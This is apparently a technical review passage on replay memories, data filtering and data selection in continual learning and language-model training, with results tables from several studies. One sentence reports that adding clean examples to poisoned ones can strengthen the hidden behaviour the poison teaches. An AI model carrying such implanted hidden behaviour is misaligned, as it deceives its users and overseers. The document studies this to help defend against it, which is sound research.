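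The proposed method, adaptive contrastive replay, fell from 35.9% to 17.8%. It stores the same number of examples for each class, giving priority to those whose predicted probability of the given label varied most over the first five epochs. These images tend to lie near the boundary between classes, while images with a consistently low probability are more likely to be outliers. The method replaces the usual loss with a contrastive one, which pulls each image's features towards a reference point for its class and away from the reference points of other classes.

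The researchers stored 500 examples and varied the rule for choosing which ones to keep, while using the new loss throughout. The first row of the table instead shows ordinary replay with the usual loss.

| Loss and retention rule | Normal images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss, reservoir sampling | 15.0% | 3.0% |
| Contrastive loss, reservoir sampling | 23.3% | 11.6% |
| Contrastive loss, random within each class | 26.2% | 12.8% |
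| Contrastive loss, lowest probability | 14.2% | 7.2% |
| Contrastive loss, most variable probability | 29.3% | 14.8% |

The network already achieved about three quarters of the gain on corrupted images with reservoir sampling, so how it trained on the stored images mattered more than which images it stored.

The training data had no added label noise, and the preference for variable predictions could backfire on data with noisy labels. Wei and colleagues' Self-Filtering drops examples with fluctuating predictions, which this rule would tend to keep. The method also used 50 training epochs per task, so it would need changes to run on a one-pass stream.

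### Training on the memory alone

Ameya Prabhu, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania introduced GDumb in 2020 as a baseline that shows how accurate a network can be when it learns only from the stored examples. GDumb stores roughly equal numbers of examples per class from the stream. When someone needs predictions, it trains a new network from scratch on those examples.

The table compares it with plain replay and with the best of the specialised replay methods above in the same experiment.

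| Study and data | Stored examples | Plain replay | GDumb | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, CIFAR-100, clean | 2,000 | 19.6% | 25.2% | 20.9% (plain replay with SPHERE) |
| Sun and colleagues, CIFAR-100, 60% noise | 2,000 | 5.1% | 7.4% | 10.9% (X-DER with SPHERE) |
| Sun and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 20% noise | 500 | 33.4% | 36.8% | 38.8% (ER-ACE with SPHERE) |
| Rezaei and Sabokrou, CIFAR-100, clean | 500 | 15.0% | 10.4% | 29.3% (adaptive contrastive replay) |
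| Rezaei and Sabokrou, CIFAR-100, clean | 2,000 | 24.1% | 25.5% | 42.2% (adaptive contrastive replay) |

On clean CIFAR-100, GDumb, which trains a network repeatedly on 2,000 stored images, was more accurate than every one-pass replay method in the comparison, even though those methods saw the whole stream. This seriously weakens claims that such methods learn well from a stream. The stream was much more useful with 50 epochs per task, and adaptive contrastive replay was then far more accurate than GDumb.

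GDumb has no protection against wrong labels, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 25.2% on clean data to 17.7%, 12.5% and 7.4% as the noise rate rose to 20%, 40% and 60%. PuriDivER, which also trains repeatedly on its memory but tries to identify and correct wrong labels, reached 38.6%, 37.2% and 32.2% at the same noise rates. Adding SPHERE raised these scores by 0.6, 1.9 and 4.0 points. In these experiments, handling wrong labels in the memory made a much larger difference than choosing which examples to replay more often.

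### Equal computation

Specialised replay is also worth its extra computation only if it helps more than using that computation for ordinary training. In 2023, Prabhu and colleagues compared continual-learning methods under a fixed computing budget, with no limit on how many examples they could store. None of the established methods beat a simple baseline that replays uniformly sampled examples.

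The MIR experiments allow a rough check in the opposite setting, with a small memory. Each MIR step needs a trial gradient, plus two losses for each of the 50 candidates. If a forward pass takes a third of the computation of training on an example, an MIR step takes about three times as much computation as a step of random replay. With 100 stored examples per class on CIFAR-10, taking five steps on each new batch instead of one raised the accuracy of random replay only from 41.3% to 42.4%. MIR reached 47.6% with one step, so extra computation alone doesn't explain its lead on that stream.

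## Filtering and replay in training language models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. The label is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Bad data here means spam, website menus, garbled characters and false statements.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, uses up to trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Developers usually filter this text heavily. They may later continue pretraining on a new subject or language, or fine-tune the model on particular tasks.

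### When unfiltered web text wins

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether pretraining needs a filter. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. On the smallest sample, they compared the full text with five filtered versions.

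| Filter | What it does | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Requires at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Drops pages with many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Keeps pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Combines the filters above with similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
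| DCLM-Baseline | Also removes duplicates and pages that a classifier rates as low quality | 2.1% | 14 million |

The aim was to find the lowest loss each version could give with any model size and any length of training. The loss was averaged over three other text collections, two of which are themselves filtered web text.

With little computation, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. The 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better on it than on the four larger filtered sets. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered sets after enough training. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a one-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text.

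The filtered sets run out of new text much sooner. Training on ten billion tokens repeats the full, unfiltered sample about 15 times, RefinedWeb 115 times and DCLM-Baseline 710 times. To check whether DCLM-Baseline did worse only because it was small, the researchers enlarged it to 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had. The unfiltered text still did better with a large enough model and enough training.

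### How far the result extends

Models trained on unfiltered text needed far more training to outperform those trained on RefinedWeb when the samples were larger. At one billion parameters, this took about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion. A sample 15 times as large therefore required about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes, while a model with 80 million parameters never did better on unfiltered text with the largest sample.

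Mohri and colleagues extrapolated these results to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, 24,000 times their largest sample. They estimate that unfiltered text would beat RefinedWeb at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, from 2025. They approximate the computation as

$$C = 6MN$$

where $M$ is the number of parameters and $N$ the number of training tokens. If training makes four passes through the collection, as one of their two estimates assumes, the model would need roughly 170 trillion parameters. Losses also sometimes rose again after very many passes, so the curves might never cross at that scale.

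The evidence is mainly measurements of loss. Scores on three sets of test questions followed roughly the same trends but were much noisier. The experiments covered only one type of model and no fine-tuning, and they used small samples, which contain fewer duplicates than the whole web. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important when computation is the bottleneck.

### Junk text and false text

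They also deliberately added two kinds of junk to the smallest sample. One was random strings of invented words, and the other was additional web pages with each page's words shuffled.

Shuffled pages and random strings both hurt the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, a model trained with added shuffled pages reached a lower loss than one trained on the original sample alone after about 11 billion training tokens, except when the shuffled text was eight times as large as the sample. Even then, the researchers expected more training to close the gap. Shuffled pages still preserve information about which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". Random strings mostly just slowed training, and they did less harm as models grew.

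A large model can probably learn junk separately from ordinary text because the two look different. Mohri and colleagues proved, in a simplified linear model, that kinds of text with completely separate inputs do not interfere with each other if the model has enough capacity. If it has too little, they compete. The theory fits a test in which the advantage of training on shuffled text disappeared when the model had to predict the first token of a page, before anything indicated whether the page was shuffled.

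False statements are different because they can share their inputs with true ones. A model that often reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" learns the wrong answer, and Mohri and colleagues state that harmful data of this kind can be constructed. They calculate when a filter would help, treating a large model's prediction as a weighted vote among similar training examples. If a share $p$ of the relevant examples is correct, and the filter keeps a share $a$ of the correct ones and $b$ of the wrong ones, the loss falls by

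$$-\log\left(p + (1-p)\frac{b}{a}\right)$$

If a filter keeps 90% of the correct examples and 20% of the wrong ones, the share of correct examples rises from 60% to 87%, as it does with a filter in front of a replay memory. Here, that share is also the probability of the right answer. If 99% of the examples were correct to begin with, the same filter raises the probability only to 99.8%. A severe filter can do harm by lowering the probability, which falls from 60% to 43% if the filter keeps 1% of the correct examples and 2% of the wrong ones.

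The researchers used a language model to check web passages on four exam subjects. Passages supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one, so filtering would help little. They describe the study as very brief, and it provides little evidence about subjects on which falsehoods are common. In Li and Sen's fine-tuning experiments, wrong answers did far more harm than typing errors.

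Diluting deliberately harmful data with clean data does not make it safe. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones can strengthen the hidden behaviour that the poisoned examples teach.

### Selecting text during training

A filter applied before training cannot respond to what the model has already learned. Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, select documents during training instead. Their program does the following:

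1. Before training, use a fixed network to turn every document into a list of 768 numbers.
2. At each step, load several times as much text as the model will train on. Score each document with a weighted sum of its numbers, and keep the highest-scoring ones.
3. During the normal training step, measure how well each document's gradient matches the gradient on a set of target examples.
4. Regularly refit the weights in the scoring rule to these measurements.

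LOOM compares examples within one batch, whereas DAiSy's scoring rule carries information from one batch to the next. The program takes a measurement every fourth step, and a measurement made $k$ measurements ago has weight $\gamma^k$. A measurement therefore loses half its weight in about 2,800 steps with $\gamma = 0.999$ and in about 26 steps with $\gamma = 0.9$.

This memory affected the results when Fan and Jaggi limited the data to 10 billion tokens and trained for 33.6 billion. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 or 0.999, the selector repeatedly chose from a narrow set of documents, and the model overfitted after about 20 billion tokens. With $\gamma$ at 0.1 or zero, the selector used far more of the data but estimated relevance less accurately. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.9 gave the best result on the target tasks and used 43% of the documents at least once.

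The data limit roughly halved the benefit of selection. Loss on the target tasks was 3.52 with random selection, 3.33 when DAiSy selected from the limited collection and 3.16 when it selected from the full one. A penalty on documents based on how often the program had already used them, much like that of Zhou and colleagues, raised coverage to 79%. The penalty reduced loss on general web text from 3.08 to 2.93 but slightly increased loss on the target tasks.

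When results on a target improved, results on general text usually got worse. In the main experiment with a 124-million-parameter model, the most selective version raised average accuracy on eight tests from 43.2% to 48.5%, but loss on general web text rose from 2.89 to 3.28. The target examples came from the training questions of five of the eight tests. When the target was ordinary web text, selection did no better than random sampling.

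FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages already filtered for educational quality, provides a better comparison. With high-quality pages of this kind as the target, DAiSy reached 46.5% accuracy, compared with 45.1% for training on random FineWeb-Edu pages. With 720 million parameters, DAiSy scored 53.1% and random selection 52.2%. These gains are modest, and Fan and Jaggi ran each setting only once.

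Selection can also make an imbalance worse. In a stream of six languages, about half of the text was Chinese. One version of DAiSy selected training text that was about 80% Chinese, even though the target contained test questions in all six languages. Loss on the other five languages rose sharply. A target of high-quality web pages led to a more even mix of languages.

At the smaller model size, DAiSy needed 13% to 51% more computing time than random selection. Two earlier selectors needed so much computing time that they did worse than random selection when given the same amount.

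### Gains now and costs later

Selecting data that helps with the current task can leave a model worse prepared for the next. *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Zeng and Yang, 2026) compares rules for choosing a quarter of the data at each stage in a sequence of tasks, such as mathematics followed by programming. The paper's own rule, LHAS, favors examples that cover neglected skills or help on a small set of likely future tasks.

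| Rule | Current task | Early learning on next task | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 |
| High loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 |
| Large gradient | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 |
| Diverse examples | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 |
| LHAS | 61.4 | 0.67 | 3.9 |

The two rules with the highest forgetting beat random selection on the current task but slowed learning on the next one. This can happen because two selections can improve the current task equally even if their gradients have different dot products with the next task's gradient.

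It is unclear whether the table in Yang and colleagues' paper reports ordinary fine-tuning runs. They don't name the model, they list alternative data sets without saying which they used, and they describe the results as coming from "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics" (LoRA trains a small set of added parameters). The reported effect sizes are therefore less convincing than the calculation.

### Replay when the training text changes

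Continued pretraining on legal documents, for example, can make a model worse at mathematics. Developers often mix in text from the original pretraining data, which means choosing how much to replay and which parts. *Replay on Demand* lets the two kinds of text compete for places in each batch. It scores a text $x$ by

$$\begin{cases} \ell(x;\theta_t) - \ell(x;\theta_A) & \text{if } x \text{ is new text} \\ \ell(x;\theta_t) - \ell(x;\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ is old text} \end{cases}$$

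Here $\theta_t$ is the current model, $\theta_A$ is a model trained only on the new text until it stops improving, and $\theta_0$ is the original pretrained model. The score for new text estimates how much the model can still learn from it, as in RHO-LOSS. The score for old text measures how much worse the model has become at predicting it. The program scores twice as many texts as it needs and trains on the highest-scoring half.

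At the start, the current model is the same as the original, so all old text scores zero and the program replays almost none. As the model learns the new text and forgets the old, replay increases, reaching 19% to 32% of each batch near the end. The program also replays more of the kinds of text that the model forgets most. When one model adapted to German, the kinds most vulnerable to forgetting appeared at up to 2.1 times their share of the replay pool.

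The table compares this method with fixed shares of replay. Lower is better in the last three columns. The final column gives the average drop in scores on tests of general abilities.

| Model and new text | Replay | Loss on new text | Rise in loss on old text | Drop on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, legal | None | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 points |
| | Fixed, 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 points |
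| | Fixed, 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 points |
| | On demand, 21% | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 points |
| Nemotron, German | None | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 points |
| | Fixed, 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 points |
| | On demand, 24% | 1.788 | 0.073 | 5.0 points |
| Qwen, German | None | 1.793 | 0.420 | 10.8 points |
| | Fixed, 17% | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 points |
| | On demand, 16% | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 points |

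Replaying even a small share of old data prevents much of the forgetting. On legal text, a method without a fixed replay share had a 43% smaller rise in loss than 10% fixed replay, but it replayed about twice as much data. Compared with 20% fixed replay, the rise was 13% smaller. The method's main advantage is that developers don't have to try several fixed shares to find a good one.

The comparisons use equal amounts of training text but not equal computation. If a forward pass on a text takes a third as much computation as training on it, scoring adds about two thirds to the total. Training the model $\theta_A$ adds further computation, although a smaller model can be used.

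Replay on demand can protect only what the replay pool represents. If the pool contains no chemistry, the program cannot detect that the model is forgetting chemistry. The Qwen experiments show a milder version of this problem. Qwen's pretraining data are not public, so the researchers used Nemotron's as a substitute. Replay on demand kept the loss on this text lower than fixed replay at 17% did, but the model's test scores fell more, especially in reasoning and mathematics.

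### Storing the most surprising text

*SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) selects which texts to keep by loss alone. It defines a text's surprise as its average loss per token. Before or after training on each task, it stores the most surprising texts, reserving the same number of places for each task.

They tested it by fine-tuning the language model T5 on 15 language tasks in sequence. The table shows final accuracy with one replayed example for every four new ones.

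| Places in memory | Reservoir sampling | Random, equal places per task | Most surprising, equal places per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 69.8% | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| 300 | 70.6% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| 500 | 69.1% | 72.4% | 73.1% |
| 1,500 | 70.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |

Much of the improvement over reservoir sampling comes from giving each task an equal share of the memory and adding a task's examples only after training on that task. Choosing examples by surprise adds at most 1.6 points, and nothing with the smallest memory. Hazard and colleagues note that two earlier studies found surprise a poor way to choose examples.

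The main experiments added no errors to the data, but SuRe's formula suggests which kinds it would store. In a 100-token review that ends with a one-token label, a wrong label might raise the loss on that token from 0.1 to 4.6 but the average loss by only 0.045, so SuRe would hardly favour mislabelled reviews. It would favour garbled text more, because garbling raises the loss on nearly every token. With 300 places for 15 tasks, each task gets 20, so if 3% of a task's 1,000 examples were garbled, those 30 could fill all its places.

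If SuRe measured surprise on the label alone, wrong labels would stand out and SuRe would collect them. This version did badly even without added errors, scoring 61.2% compared with 72.1% when surprise was measured on whole texts. Hazard and colleagues suggest that it stored examples from only a few classes.

Replay on Demand is less likely to choose garbled text because its score subtracts the original model's loss, so text that neither model can predict scores about zero. But if the original model had memorised a false statement and the new text corrected it, the loss on that statement would rise. The program might then replay the false statement and undo the correction, as MIR can with a wrong label.

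### Streams that fill with model-written text

The web pages in Mohri and colleagues' experiments date from before 2023, so they probably contain little text written by language models. Later collections contain more, so a model trained on them may learn from the output of earlier models. Over several rounds, this can lead to model collapse, in which errors build up and the models lose information about human text.

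In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that performance kept getting worse when model-written data replaced the real data, but not when it accumulated alongside the real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work in which models trained on accumulated data still ended up worse than models trained on real data alone.

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analysed a simple model that estimates the probability of each next token by counting. In round $t$, it trains on $n_t$ examples. A share $\alpha_t$ is new human text, and the previous model wrote the rest. The expected squared error is

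$$R_t = \frac{n_0R_0}{n_t} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n_t}\right)(1-\alpha_t)^2R_{t-1}$$

The first term is the chance error in the new sample, and the second is the previous model's error, passed on through the text it generated. If every round has the same large number of examples, the error levels off at 1.3 times its initial value with 50% human text and 5.3 times with 10%. With no human text, it grows to $n$ times the initial value, where $n$ is the number of examples per round. If the number of examples grows without limit, any constant share of human text eventually brings the error to zero.

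A detector can try to remove model-written text before training. This changes the mixture in the same way as a filter that keeps wrong labels out of a replay memory. Suppose 10% of the text is human, and the detector rejects 20% of the human text and lets through 30% of the model-written text. The human share rises to 23%, but only 35% of the examples remain. The long-run error falls from 5.3 to 2.5 times the initial value if the program can collect more text to replace what it discards, but rises to 7.1 times if it cannot.

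In this simple model, filtering a fixed supply of text always raises the long-run error, even with a perfect detector of model-written text. Text written by earlier models still carries what they learned from human text, so removing it loses information. Real language models make systematic mistakes that the calculation leaves out, so filtering may be more useful in practice.

Detection also becomes harder as models improve. Bakshi and Chakraborty use a standard bound, $e_1 + e_2 \geq 1 - D$. The term $e_1$ is the share of human text the detector rejects, $e_2$ is the share of model-written text it lets through, and $D$ measures the difference between human and model-written examples on a scale from 0 to 1. If $D$ is 0.1 and the detector rejects 20% of the human text, it must let through at least 70% of the model-written text. If the human share was 10% before filtering, it then rises to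 only about 11%.

They also trained a small GPT-2 language model on film plots over several rounds. When every round after the first used only model-written plots, the model became much worse at predicting unseen human plots. Keeping the old plots and adding the new ones prevented a large decline but didn't improve its predictions. Predictions did improve in one of the two settings that included new human plots in every round, but the paper describes these settings inconsistently, so it's unclear which one.

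Keeping all the old data is most useful when no new human text arrives. In that case, accumulation keeps the error within 2.6 times its initial value in the counting model with a fixed number of new examples per round. When new human text keeps arriving and each round is larger than the last, accumulation can slow improvement, because the output of early, less accurate models stays in the training set.
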